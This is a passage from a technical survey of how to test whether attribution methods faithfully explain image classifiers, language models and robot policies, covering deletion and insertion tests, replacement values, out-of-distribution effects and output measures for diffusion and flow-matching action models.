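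Bin Zaqy and Bent do not conclude that the deletion test is wrong. The test measures how far the prediction moves after a large change to the image, while their correction concerns the effect of very small changes. A pixel chosen for its effect on the cosine may still move the angle, especially if the network computes length and direction from shared features. A gradient map can also score badly on the deletion test because the network's response levels off, pixels interact or the blank pixels cause artefacts. They say that only independent ground truth could show that the test itself had failed, and none exists for the plant photographs.

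Other tasks gave different results. For gaze direction, accounting for the decoder increased the movement from deleting 10% of the pixels by 44%, from 4.5 to 6.5 degrees, but the advantage disappeared once most of the image was gone. For object rotation, the average movement was 48.9 degrees for explanations of the sum of the raw outputs, 49.2 for explanations of a single number computed after decoding, and 63.0 for explanations that followed every direction in which the rotation could change. The single number is unaffected by anything the decoder ignores, but explaining it barely increased the movement because it doesn't capture most of the ways a rotation can change. Bin Zaqy and Bent therefore recommend checking invariance and deletion performance separately.

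### Conflicts between insertion and deletion

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, report that insertion and deletion gave contradictory results in their experiments, and cite earlier work in which methods that did well on one test did badly on the other. They tested six attribution methods on three image classifiers, using everyday and medical images. They replaced pixels with the average colour in steps of 5% and recorded the classifier's accuracy.

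Both tests stopped at 45%, so deletion used only images that were at least 55% intact and insertion used only images that were at most 45% intact. The two tests therefore never evaluated the same altered image. This would not matter if the parts contributed independently to the recorded output, because restoring the top 20% would then raise the output by exactly as much as deleting the top 20% would lower it. When the replacement values are the same, a conflict at the same fraction therefore suggests that parts interact or that the model responds erratically to altered images, but it does not show which test is wrong.

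Nielsen and colleagues propose a test that avoids deletion. It adds a faint copy of the heat map to the image, repeats this several times, and treats the map that lowers accuracy fastest as the most faithful. The plain gradient did best, as they had expected. But the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change to the image alters the output fastest, so the test favours it in the same way that deletion favours methods built on masking. The test also measures sensitivity to small changes, which can be low even for features the classifier relies on. If a classifier identifies a face with complete certainty, its output may hardly change when a faint pattern is added over the face, even though that output depends entirely on the face.

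### How far small controlled models can settle it

A controlled model is most useful for finding failures. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attribution method that fails on their network isn't faithful on every model, but one that passes may still fail elsewhere. The same is true of measures. Insertion's correlation of 0.02 in the erratic version shows that insertion can rank methods almost at random, even with a network that only counts colours, but Sensitivity-n's 0.81 doesn't prove that it will do well on a trained policy.

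Controlled models can also isolate the cause of a failure. Zhang and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients failed their F1 threshold of 0.5 with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour. Only the baseline had changed, so it was responsible. The choice of baseline also matters on real photographs, but this fix isn't available there because nobody knows which baseline is the true one.

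The size of an effect may not carry over either. Bin Zaqy and Bent used artificial images and a network with separate branches for the relevant and irrelevant halves. They gradually mixed features from the relevant half into the irrelevant half's branch, which still couldn't affect the prediction. As they did, the advantage of respecting the decoder, measured as the extra share of attribution on the relevant half, fell from 0.63 to 0.40. In a different network that processed both halves together from the start, the advantage was at most 0.007 for Grad-CAM. Trained networks usually share features across the whole image, so errors that are large in a network with separate branches may be small in practice.

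*AttributionLab* covers convolutional and simple feed-forward networks and leaves transformers to later work. All of its relevant pixels count equally, whereas a robot policy may depend heavily on a gripper, slightly on a table edge, and on a cup only when the gripper is open. The correlation of 0.61 for deletion therefore does not estimate how often deletion AUC will pick the better explanation for such a policy.

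## What happens when the altered input is unlike anything the model was trained on?

A deletion test is meant to remove information from a model's input, but blacking out part of a photograph also adds information. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, give the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white cats. Painting part of the image black adds evidence for a black cat, so the model's confidence may rise even though the test has deleted something the model relied on. A half-black image is also out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike any training photograph, and nothing in the model's training ensures that its output on such an image is meaningful. When the output drops, the cause may be the image's odd appearance rather than the missing part, and the deletion curve alone can't show which.

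### How an odd response distorts each measure

Log-likelihood has no lower bound, so one extreme response can dominate an average. Suppose a Gaussian policy has σ = 0.1 on each of ten inputs. Masking method 1's top patch moves the mean action by 0.2 on every input, which lowers the log-likelihood by 2 nats. Masking method 2's top patch moves the mean by only 0.1 on nine inputs, a drop of 0.5 nats. On the tenth input, the unfamiliar black square moves the mean by 1, a drop of 50 nats. Method 2 averages 5.45 nats and method 1 averages 2, although method 1 found the more influential patch on nine of the ten inputs. The median drop is 2 nats for method 1 and 0.5 for method 2, so the median ranks method 1 higher.

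Using probabilities limits how much any one input can affect the result. In the same example, the probability density of the original action falls by 86% on average for method 1 and by 45% for method 2. But a bounded measure can still rank methods wrongly. Suppose deleting patch A with a neutral filling lowers a class probability from 0.9 to 0.4, and deleting patch B lowers it to 0.7. If a black square over B looks like some other object, the probability may fall to 0.1, and the method that ranks B first then appears better than one that ranks A first. The curve still looks normal because all of these values lie between 0 and 1.

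The fully emptied input is usually the least familiar to the model in the test, and with min-max normalisation, an odd output there also rescales every other point.

### Why the ranking changes with the replacement value

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much the replacement value matters. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet50 classifier and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated it with different replacement values. The eleven values in the study included black, a random colour, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spatial frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods changed so much between values that a researcher could favour a method by choosing the value.

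Part of this happens even in a linear model, where a given change to a pixel has the same effect on any image, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain that part. If a pixel has weight w and brightness x, replacing x with r lowers the output by w(x − r). For example, suppose a two-pixel model has the output x₁ − 2x₂, and an image has x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Replacement | Drop from replacing pixel 1 | Drop from replacing pixel 2 |
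|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| White (1) | −0.1 | 1.6 |

Pixel 1 should rank first if the replacement is black, and pixel 2 if it is white. Both rankings are correct, because the first is based on how darkening a pixel changes the output and the second on how brightening it does.

Picard and colleagues prove a version of this for whole attribution methods. When deleted pixels become zero, RISE, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which blanks one part at a time) and the gradient multiplied by the input all give the best possible deletion order for a linear model. When the tester adds random noise to the pixels instead, the best order depends only on the model's weights, not on the pixels' brightness. The printed proof for noise has a sign error, and the order it recommends gives the highest deletion score instead of the lowest. After correcting the error, the best order still differs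 between the two replacements.

Insertion gave much more stable rankings than deletion on ResNet50, but about 80% of its score came from altered images far from the training data. Picard and colleagues measured distance between the classifier's internal representation of each altered image and that of the nearest training image. Most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data, because deletion curves fall early and most of their area accumulates while the photograph is still largely intact.

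They attribute insertion's stability to the fact that every insertion test, whatever the replacement value, starts from an unfamiliar image and gives the best score to the method that makes it familiar to the model in the fewest steps. If so, the rankings are stable because they keep measuring the same side effect. On a vision transformer, a different type of classifier, insertion was somewhat less stable and deletion was as unreliable as before. An earlier study had found that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gave consistent rankings, but the rankings changed when Picard and colleagues tried replacement values that remove more information.

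They want a replacement value that removes information without making the image unfamiliar to the model, but none of the standard values did both. The values that lowered the classifier's logits most also moved the image furthest from the training data. For most of the values they tried, ResNet50 confidently predicted a class when given an image made up only of that value, so these values were not neutral inputs.

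Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate replacement image for each model. An optimiser starts with the average strength of each spatial frequency in the training images and rearranges the frequencies until the inputs to the classifier's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The resulting pattern looks different for every model and achieved a better trade-off between removing information and staying familiar. This result follows partly from the optimisation itself, because a pattern that drives the internal features to zero will also produce small logits. The optimisation covers only the complete pattern, not a photograph with one patch of it pasted in. They do not test whether rankings based on the pattern are closer to a known answer.

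### Retraining, and training a model to accept masks

Another approach, remove and retrain (ROAR), proposed by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, makes altered inputs familiar by training on them. The tester deletes the top-ranked parts from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. If the attribution method found important parts, the new model should do worse than one trained after random deletions.

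Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that ROAR tests the retrained model rather than the one the user wants explained. Suppose a policy uses only the left of two redundant cameras. After the tester deletes the left images, the retrained policy learns to use the right camera and performs just as well, which wrongly suggests that the left camera was unimportant to the original policy. If the correct label determines which words an explanation marks, the new model may also infer the label from the pattern of gaps. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since testing five attribution methods at nine cut-offs requires training 45 models, before any repeats.

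Madsen and colleagues instead train one model to cope with missing words. While fine-tuning RoBERTa, they mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each batch and leave the other half intact. On 16 datasets this did not reduce accuracy on normal text, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the training data. When every word was masked, a model with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, a clear sign that it could not handle masks. With the new training, a statistical test generally found no difference between the masked inputs and familiar ones, though such a test can't prove that there is none.

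They then mask the top-ranked words step by step and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from masking random words. A score of 0% means no better than random, and 100% means accuracy falls at once to its level on fully masked text. On SST-2, a film-review dataset, the plain gradient scored 40%. Masking each word in turn and recording the effect scored 171%. Scores above 100% are possible because a method that separates evidence for and against a label can push the model to the wrong answer. Multiplying the gradient by the input, with signs kept, scored −12%.

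Masking-based methods did best throughout. Madsen and colleagues expected this because the model now handles masks properly, but these methods may also benefit from resembling the test, as RISE may. The test also recalculates the explanation after every masking step, so its score describes a series of explanations rather than the single one a user would see. The biggest drawback is that the model needs this training before deployment. Fine-tuning a finished model just to test it changes the model, and Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to ROAR.

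### Filling the gap with something realistic

A tester can try to make the altered inputs look natural without changing the model. Zhu and colleagues propose FUD, a test that deletes pixels from least to most important and fills the gaps with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The gaps start as random noise, which the diffusion model removes in steps, and the test resets the surviving pixels to their original values after each step. An explanation scores better if the classifier stays more confident in its original class.

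Realistic filling has its own weakness. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heat map marks the snow, so the tester deletes it, but the generator paints new snow in its place. The prediction does not change, so the heat map fails the test. In another of their examples, a random mask and a structured one led to nearly the same reconstructed image, so the two would get similar deletion scores.

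FUD is meant to prevent this by using the classifier's gradient to steer the filling away from the predicted class. The steering starts only once the image is nearly realistic, which in one of the paper's experiments meant the last 5% of the steps. The layout of a generated image is largely settled by then, so it is unclear whether the steering could remove a whole snowy background. Following the gradient could also lower the classifier's confidence through tiny, meaningless changes, as adversarial attacks do. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for tests that keep only the unimportant pixels, and give it as one reason not to use FUD for those tests.

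Images altered with FUD do resemble real ones more closely than images with zeroed pixels do. On ResNet-50, an automatic detector scored 0.90 at telling images with zeroed pixels from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.69 on FUD's images. But ROAD, an earlier method that estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and needs much less computation, had already achieved 0.71.

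FUD also ranks attribution methods very differently from insertion and deletion. Of eleven methods, ISA had the best insertion score but came tenth under FUD, and BIG came first under FUD but ninth on deletion. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation is −0.02 between FUD and insertion and 0.23 between FUD and deletion. Zhu and colleagues present the new ranking as more reliable, partly because confidence falls more smoothly under FUD. But a test that produces smooth curves can still favour the wrong method, and they did not test FUD on a model whose relevant pixels are known. FUD takes about four seconds per image at their settings, so comparing eleven methods on 1,000 images takes about 12 hours for one classifier.

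For text, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses a second language model to rewrite the words that the attribution method ranks as most important. The tester masks the top 10% of the words, and the second model fills the gaps with fluent text intended to change the first model's answer. If the answer stays the same, the tester masks another 10%, up to half the text. An attribution method is more faithful if fewer words need to be rewritten to change the answer.

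An altered text counted as out-of-distribution if the tested model gave it a lower likelihood than it gave 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the percentage of such texts on SST-2 for Gemma-2b-instruct, a general-purpose language model, when different attribution methods are used to select the words to alter. The ranges cover results from three editors.

| Replacement for important words | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
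|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent rewriting | 1.4–8.3 | 1.3–10.9 | 1.7–6.4 |
| Nothing (words deleted) | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Words hidden from attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Mask symbol | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown-word symbol | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

Simply deleting the words KernelSHAP chose produced four times as many unfamiliar texts as deleting the words the gradient norm chose. A comparison based on deletion would therefore partly measure how unfamiliar each method's choices make the text. For this model, rankings of attribution methods agreed well across the three editors but poorly across the other replacements.

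For Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the task, at most 2.3% of texts were out-of-distribution, whichever replacement was used, and all the rankings agreed well. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to such alterations. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language, so a detector based on the model's own likelihoods may miss some unnatural texts.

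Rewriting the input makes the test result depend on the editor's skill as well as on the explanation. The editor might also flip the answer by exploiting a shortcut in the tested model. On SST-2 with the fine-tuned model, the editors had to mask 32% to 36% of the words to flip the answer when gradient norms determined the choice, and 44% to 46% when the choice was random. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP did no better than random choice. With the general-purpose model on AG-News, no attribution method consistently beat random choice.

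### Keeping the amount of retained input equal

A comparison can also be unfair because one method's altered inputs keep more of the original than another's. Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency have this problem because the attribution scores determine how much of the text is kept. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measures the effect on film reviews with a Llama model.

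| Attribution method | Average words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (the paper's own) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second of the eight methods tested, probably because they kept the most text. The paper's corrected measures, π-Soft-NC for comprehensiveness and π-Soft-NS for sufficiency, fix the expected share of words at a target π. For m words with scores s₁ to sₘ between 0 and 1, the tester finds the power α for which

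(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

For example, the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would keep 75% of a four-word text on average, and 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 would keep 25%. To reach a target of 50%, α is 2.56 for the first set, which changes the scores to 0.76, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.27. For the second set, α is 0.37 and the scores become 0.92, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.33. The words keep their ranking, but a word that the second method scored at 0.05 now has a one-in-three chance of staying. The paper repeats this for targets from 5% to 95% and takes the area under the resulting curve.

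After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models in the study. The comprehensiveness results were less clear, because random scores still beat three of the eight real attribution methods on one model. Most methods outperformed random scores only when π was above about 0.5.

The correction also does not make the altered texts natural, because the test still erases words by setting their internal representations to zero. The comprehensiveness scores are normalised, so a score above 1 means partial erasure disturbed the model more than complete erasure. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the averages for one model ranged from 1.56 to 2.40. These large values dominate that model's average over five datasets. Grad-ELLM ranks first on that average and Value Zeroing eighth of nine, but without BoolQ, Value Zeroing would rank first and Grad-ELLM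 fourth.

### Checks a tester can run

The easiest check is to repeat the test with different kinds of replacement values, such as black, the average colour, a blur and a generated filling. If one attribution method scores best with all of them, the choice of value probably didn't determine the result. If the best method changes, the tester should report this and say which comparison suits the question. Running the model on the replacement value alone also helps, because a confident prediction on a supposedly empty image means that the value itself carries information.

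Deleting an equally large random set of parts shows how much of the drop comes from damaging the input at all. If removing the top-ranked quarter of an image lowers the log-likelihood by 3 nats and removing a random quarter lowers it by 2.6, the choice of parts accounts for only 0.4 nats. The random set should also have a similar shape, because a model may respond differently to scattered black pixels than to one solid black block, even if its output depends on neither region. Moving the original mask to random positions keeps the shape the same.

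When a generative model edits the input, the tester can also have it make an edit that removes nothing, to check for the effect of editing artefacts. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses an image editor to remove single objects from photographs and measures how much the answer probabilities of vision-language models change. As a control, the same editor processes the image with an instruction to preserve its content. Removing objects changed the answers more than this reconstruction did, so editing artefacts alone do not explain the effect.

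However, an editor that preserves everything has no gap to fill, so this control can miss artefacts that appear only where an object has been removed. The paper therefore also separates removed objects that are relevant to the question from those that should not matter. If removing an irrelevant object changes the answer about as much as removing a relevant one, either the editing is disturbing the model or the model relies on objects it should ignore. Repeating the removal with a different editor can help to tell which, since this would probably change the artefacts but not the model's reliance on the object.

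## What should be measured when the output is a robot action?

To run a deletion test on a robot policy, the tester needs a number that changes as the policy departs from its original action. The log-likelihood of that action is the obvious choice, but only some policies allow it to be calculated with little computation. For the others, the tester must substitute a training loss or compare the actions themselves. These measures all give the same normalised curve for a Gaussian policy with constant variance, but they can give completely different curves when a policy has two ways of doing a task.

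### Policies that output tokens

Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) split the range of each action dimension into bins and predict one bin after another, much as a language model predicts words. For an action made up of tokens a₁ to aₘ, the log-likelihood is

log p(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

The tester feeds the original tokens back into the policy along with the altered input and adds up their log-probabilities. The sum is the tokens' exact log-likelihood, and a transformer can compute it in one forward pass.

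However, this likelihood ignores the distance between bins. Suppose a policy uses 256 bins between −1 and 1 and gives bin 100 a probability of 0.9 on the full input. Deleting patch A lowers that probability to 0.1 and moves the other 0.8 to bin 101, while deleting patch B moves the same 0.8 to bin 200. Both deletions lower the log-likelihood of bin 100 by log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 nats, but deleting patch A changes the most likely command by only 0.008, while deleting patch B changes it by 0.78.

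A tester who cares about movement can use the earth mover's distance, which multiplies the probability that shifted by how far it shifted. It is 0.006 for patch A and 0.63 for patch B. Because each token's distribution depends on the earlier tokens, the distance is easiest to calculate one dimension at a time, with those tokens held at their original values.

### Diffusion policies and the lower bound

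In training, a diffusion policy receives demonstrated actions mixed with random noise ε and learns to predict the noise. Its denoising loss for an action a on an input x is

denoising loss(a, x) = average over ε and i of ‖ε − ε̂(√ᾱᵢ a + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) ε, x, i)‖²

Here ε̂ is the network's prediction, i is the denoising step, and ᾱᵢ sets how much of the action remains visible at that step. *CUPID* describes this loss as proportional to a variational lower bound on the log-likelihood. Strictly, that holds only if the loss weights the steps as the bound requires, but the loss above weights them equally.

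Even the correctly weighted bound can mislead. Write B for the bound and g for the gap between it and the true log-likelihood, which is never negative. Then, for an altered input x′,

log-likelihood change = (B(x) − B(x′)) + (g(x) − g(x′))

Suppose the log-likelihood of the original action is −1.0 on the full input and −1.5 after a deletion, a drop of 0.5 nats. If the gap between the log-likelihood and its lower bound is 0.9 on the full input and 0.1 on the altered one, the bound rises from −1.9 to −1.6, and the deletion seems to have made the action more likely. In practice, the bound may more often overstate the drop, because the gap reflects how imperfectly the network reverses the noising process and may widen on an altered image unlike the training data.

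### Flow-matching policies

A flow-matching policy mixes action and noise along a straight line, zₜ = tε + (1 − t)a, and learns the velocity v̂ of the movement along it. The correct velocity is ε − a, so the loss is

flow-matching loss(a, x) = average over ε and t of ‖v̂(zₜ, x, t) − (ε − a)‖²

These policies also have a likelihood. The tester starts at the action and follows the learned velocity from t = 0 to t = 1, where the path ends at some noise value z₁. The change-of-variables formula then gives

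log p(a | x) = log N(z₁; 0, I) + ∫₀¹ div v̂(zₜ, x, t) dt

N(z₁; 0, I) is the density of z₁ under the standard normal distribution that supplies the noise. The integral corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the action space. The divergence, div v̂, is the sum of each velocity component's rate of change with respect to the corresponding action component.

That sum makes the calculation slow, because each component needs its own backward pass through the network. *POKE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that an action from π0.5, a flow-matching VLA, consists of 70 numbers. With 10 integration steps, scoring one altered input would take 700 backward passes, and a deletion curve with 21 points would take 14,700. Hutchinson's estimator replaces the 70 passes at each step with one pass along a random direction, which adds noise to the result. The formula also assumes infinitely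 small steps, but the policy generates its actions in a few large ones, so the distribution the formula describes differs slightly from the one the policy samples from.

The flow-matching loss is much cheaper, but it responds differently to the width σ of the action distribution. For a one-dimensional Gaussian policy that has learned its flow perfectly, the loss has an exact formula, in which 0.785 is a quarter of π:

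flow-matching loss(a, x) = 0.785 × (σ + (a − μ)²/σ)

If deletion moves the mean from μ to μ′ and the tester tracks the policy's original mean, the loss rises by 0.785 × (μ − μ′)²/σ, while the log-likelihood drops by (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²). The table compares the two measures for a shift of 0.2.

| Measure | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in log-likelihood | 2 nats | 0.08 nats | 25 |
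| Rise in flow-matching loss | 0.31 | 0.06 | 5 |
| Squared shift of the mean | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |

The loss therefore still depends on output scale, but less steeply. If the squared error at each t is multiplied by (1 − t)/t before averaging, the rise in the average exactly equals the drop in log-likelihood, because these are the weights of the lower bound. The weight grows without limit as t approaches 0, so the tester has to use the same ε and t for both inputs and compute the difference between them for each draw.

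### The surrogates in CUPID and ATHENA

Robotics researchers have already used such losses instead of the log-likelihood, but mainly to attribute behaviour to training data. A task in *CUPID* shows how this differs from attribution to inputs. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and in the demonstrations a white background usually accompanied a horizontal pull. The trained policy often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when another book lay on top, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials. *CUPID* looks for the demonstrations that caused this, and removing the ones it found raised success to 84%. A deletion test would instead remove the white background from the policy's current image and check whether the planned motion changes.

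To score a demonstration, *CUPID* estimates how giving it more weight in training would change the log-likelihood of the actions that the policy took in trial runs. When *CUPID* replaced that log-likelihood with the negative denoising loss, the training examples with the highest scores rarely resembled the situations they had supposedly influenced. It therefore uses the average squared size of the predicted noise, ‖ε̂‖², instead, estimated from 64 random draws. It cites earlier findings that scores based on this quantity better predict how a diffusion model's loss changes when an example is left out of training.

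*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to π₀, a flow-matching VLA with 3.3 billion parameters. It replaces the log-likelihood with the average squared velocity, ‖v̂‖². On 50 simulated tasks, a policy trained on the half of the demonstrations selected by the method succeeded in 43.36% of trials under standard conditions, compared with 43.42% for a policy trained on all of them. With randomised scenes, the policy trained on the selected half did better, at 17.30% against 15.44%. These results support the method as a whole but do not isolate the effect of using ‖v̂‖² in place of the log-likelihood.

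Neither surrogate suits a deletion test, because neither compares the prediction with a target. For the Gaussian policy with σ = 0.1 and a mean action of 0.5, the average squared velocity for the original action rises by 0.80 if deletion moves the mean to 0.7, but falls by 0.17 if deletion moves it to 0.3. The log-likelihood drops by 2 nats in both cases. The change in the surrogate depends on whether the mean action moves towards or away from zero, and the position of zero depends only on how the engineers chose to represent actions. Xu and colleagues value the surrogate partly because it needs no expert velocity as a target on trial runs, but in a deletion test the policy's own original action provides the target ε − a.

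*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) uses the flow-matching loss to study how instructions affect two VLAs trained with it, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It alters the instructions in a sample of 10,000 recorded steps and measures each model's loss against the demonstrator's action. It then restores activations from the unaltered run to find the layers through which the instruction affects the loss. In both models, the loss changed a lot when the instruction was empty or a direction was reversed, such as "left" to "right", and much less when the instruction named objects missing from the scene.

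An unchanged loss in such a test does not prove that the instruction had no effect. In the Gaussian formula, the loss depends on the distance between the predicted mean and the demonstrator's action, so it stays the same if the mean moves from 0.1 above that action to 0.1 below it. Wulff and Cangelosi draw conclusions only about whether and where language affects the action, not about whether the models interpret it correctly. They also found that a fast gradient approximation matched the measured effects closely for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so a tester who uses gradients to avoid rerunning a policy should still rerun it to check some of the results.

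### Comparing the actions themselves

The squared action difference, ‖a − a′‖², can be computed without a likelihood. This makes it the natural measure for policies that output a single action by regression, since they don't define a distribution over actions. A tester could treat the action as the mean of a Gaussian, but would have to choose the variance arbitrarily.

The measure's main weakness is that it depends on the units. In this invented example, deleting patch A moves the robot's hand and deleting patch B turns its wrist. The policy's standard deviations are 0.01 metres for the hand and 0.1 radians for the wrist.

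| Patch deleted | Shift | Squared difference, metres and radians | Squared difference, centimetres and radians | Log-likelihood drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 m | 0.0004 | 4 | 2 nats |
| B | 0.1 rad | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 nats |

Patch B matters more in metres, and patch A matters more in centimetres. The log-likelihood change is the same in both. If b is the action in new units, its density is

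p(b | x) = p(a | x) × |det J|

where J, the Jacobian, contains the derivatives of the old numbers with respect to the new ones. Switching from metres to centimetres divides the density by 100, which lowers the log-likelihood by 4.6 nats. But the conversion does not depend on the input, so it lowers the log-likelihood by the same 4.6 nats on the full and the altered image, and the change between them stays the same. The flow-matching loss lacks this property. If engineers double all the numbers that represent an action and retrain the Gaussian policy, the same deletion raises its loss twice as much.

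The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians of equal width σ is (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²), which is proportional to the squared difference between their means. For a Gaussian policy of fixed width, the squared difference, the log-likelihood and the flow-matching loss therefore rank all deletions in the same order, and min-max normalisation gives them the same curve. The three measures differ when the width varies between dimensions or inputs, or when the distribution has several modes.

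Lee and colleagues provide evidence that the size of the action change can identify which image tokens a policy needs. They divide the camera images of π0.5 into 512 tokens and use gradients to estimate how far the action would move if they replaced each token with the average token from the same camera. They then run the policy on the simulated LIBERO tasks, keeping only 32 tokens after its first few layers. The policy succeeded in 88.9% of trials when they kept the tokens with the largest estimated effect, 47.4% when they used a ranking based on attention, and 17.6% when they chose at random. With all the tokens, it succeeded in 96.5%.

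They also trained a small network to predict these scores without the gradient calculation. Keeping the 32 tokens with the highest predicted scores gave 79.1%, and choosing dissimilar tokens from among the high scorers gave 90.8%. Scores for single tokens evidently don't account for redundancy between tokens, just as scores for single patches don't account for redundancy between patches.

### Two ways round an obstacle

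Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and its policy puts half the probability on a narrow mode at +1 and half on a narrow mode at −1. A tester samples one action on the full image, deletes a patch that has no effect on the policy, and samples another action. Half the time the two actions go to opposite sides and their squared difference is about 4, so the expected squared difference is about 2, while the log-likelihood change is 0.

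Now suppose that deleting a different patch cuts the weight of the mode at +1 from 0.5 to 0.05. If the tester's sampled action was +1, its log-likelihood falls by log(0.5/0.05) = 2.3 nats. If it was −1, its log-likelihood rises by 0.64 nats, because that mode's weight grows from 0.5 to 0.95. The average over both cases is a drop of 0.83 nats. The expected squared difference between the sampled action and a fresh sample is 3.8 for the action at +1 and 0.2 for the one at −1, which again averages 2. With fresh samples, the average squared difference cannot distinguish a patch that determines the route from one that has no effect.

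Comparing mean actions instead can miss a dangerous change in the policy. The original policy's mean action is 0, which would steer the robot straight into the obstacle. If deleting a patch made the policy take that action, the mean would still be 0.

The log-likelihood can also fall more when the modes shift than when the robot changes route. If each mode has a width of 0.01 and deletion shifts both modes by 0.05, the log-likelihood of the sampled action falls by 12.5 nats, over five times as much as when the robot nearly abandons that side of the obstacle. To check whether the route changed, a tester can group the sampled actions by side and compare the proportions before and after deletion.

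### Sharing the sampling noise

A tester can remove sampling noise from the action difference by starting the policy from the same random noise on both inputs. The two actions are then identical if the deletion has no effect. *PERTURBOT* (Liu, Sima et al., 2026) uses this method to test π0.5 for shortcuts, such as reaching for whatever object is nearest the wrist camera.

GroundFscore measures how a policy's action changes under two kinds of edits to recorded observations. Some edits should leave the action unchanged, such as adding an object away from the robot's path. For these, the size of the action change is divided by the size of a reference action. This ratio would be inflated when the robot is barely moving, so the divisor has a minimum of one tenth of its median. Other edits should change the action in a known direction, such as naming a different object. For these, the measure is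 the fraction of the required change that the policy makes. GroundFscore is high only if the policy does well on both kinds of edits.

Across 36 trained policies, GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the policies avoided failures in robot trials designed to expose these shortcuts, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. A score based only on the edits that should not matter had a correlation of 0.44 and ranked a policy with no wrist camera above the ordinary one. If deleting part of the input changes the action only slightly, that part may be irrelevant, or the policy may be ignoring an input it needs.

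Shared noise fixes the obstacle example only if the tester averages over many draws. In one dimension, a flow keeps noise values in order, so positive noise leads to +1 and negative noise to −1. After the deletion cuts the weight of +1 to 0.05, only noise above 1.64 leads there. The 45% of draws between 0 and 1.64 switch from +1 to −1. The other 55% give the same action as before, so a tester who used a single draw would miss the effect more often than not.

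| Measure, averaged over draws | Irrelevant patch | Patch that decides the route |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference, fresh noise | 2 | 2 |
| Squared difference, shared noise | 0 | 1.8 |
| Log-likelihood change | 0 | 0.83 nats |

A single noise draw can also exaggerate a patch's effect. If deleting the patch cuts the weight of +1 only from 0.5 to 0.49, 1% of draws still switch sides, and a tester who happened to use one of them would conclude that the patch controls the route. Gradients can understate the effect. With a starting noise value of 1, a tiny change to the image leaves the action at +1, so the gradient is close to zero even though deleting the whole patch sends the robot to the other side. Lee and colleagues use one noise draw per observation and report that their rankings vary little between draws, but their scores come from gradients, which would not detect such a switch.

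If a sampler adds fresh noise at every denoising step, the tester has to reuse the whole noise sequence, not just the starting noise. A tester who cannot control the noise can use the energy distance, which needs only samples. It is twice the average distance between an original and an altered action, minus both the average distance between two original actions and the average distance between two altered ones. In the obstacle example, it is 0 for the irrelevant patch and 0.81 for the patch that decides the route. Like the squared difference, it depends on the units.

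### Long action chunks

Log-likelihood changes add up over the steps of a chunk, as they do over action dimensions. OpenVLA-OFT, a regression policy that Lee and colleagues also tested, outputs eight steps of seven numbers. If the numbers in a chunk of that size varied independently and a deletion shifted each by half its standard deviation, the log-likelihood would drop by 7 nats. The π₀ policies in *CUPID* predict 50 steps. With seven numbers per step, the same relative shift would lower the log-likelihood by 44 nats.

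A probability curve is almost useless at that size, because a drop of 44 nats divides the probability by about 10¹⁹. If the first of 20 deletions causes such a drop and the later ones don't reverse it, the curve falls from 1 to practically 0 in one step, and the area under it is 0.025 however well the method ranked the remaining parts. The tester can avoid this by plotting the log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the chunk.

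Division does not correct for the dependence between neighbouring steps. Suppose one number varies over eight steps with a correlation of 0.9 between any two of them. If deletion moves all eight values in the same direction by half a standard deviation, the joint log-likelihood falls by only 0.14 nats, because the policy often varies in this way. It falls by 10 nats if the moves are the same size but alternate in direction. The squared difference is the same in both cases. The steady shift would carry the arm off course, while the alternating moves would largely cancel out, so the likelihood gives far more weight to the change that matters less for the task.

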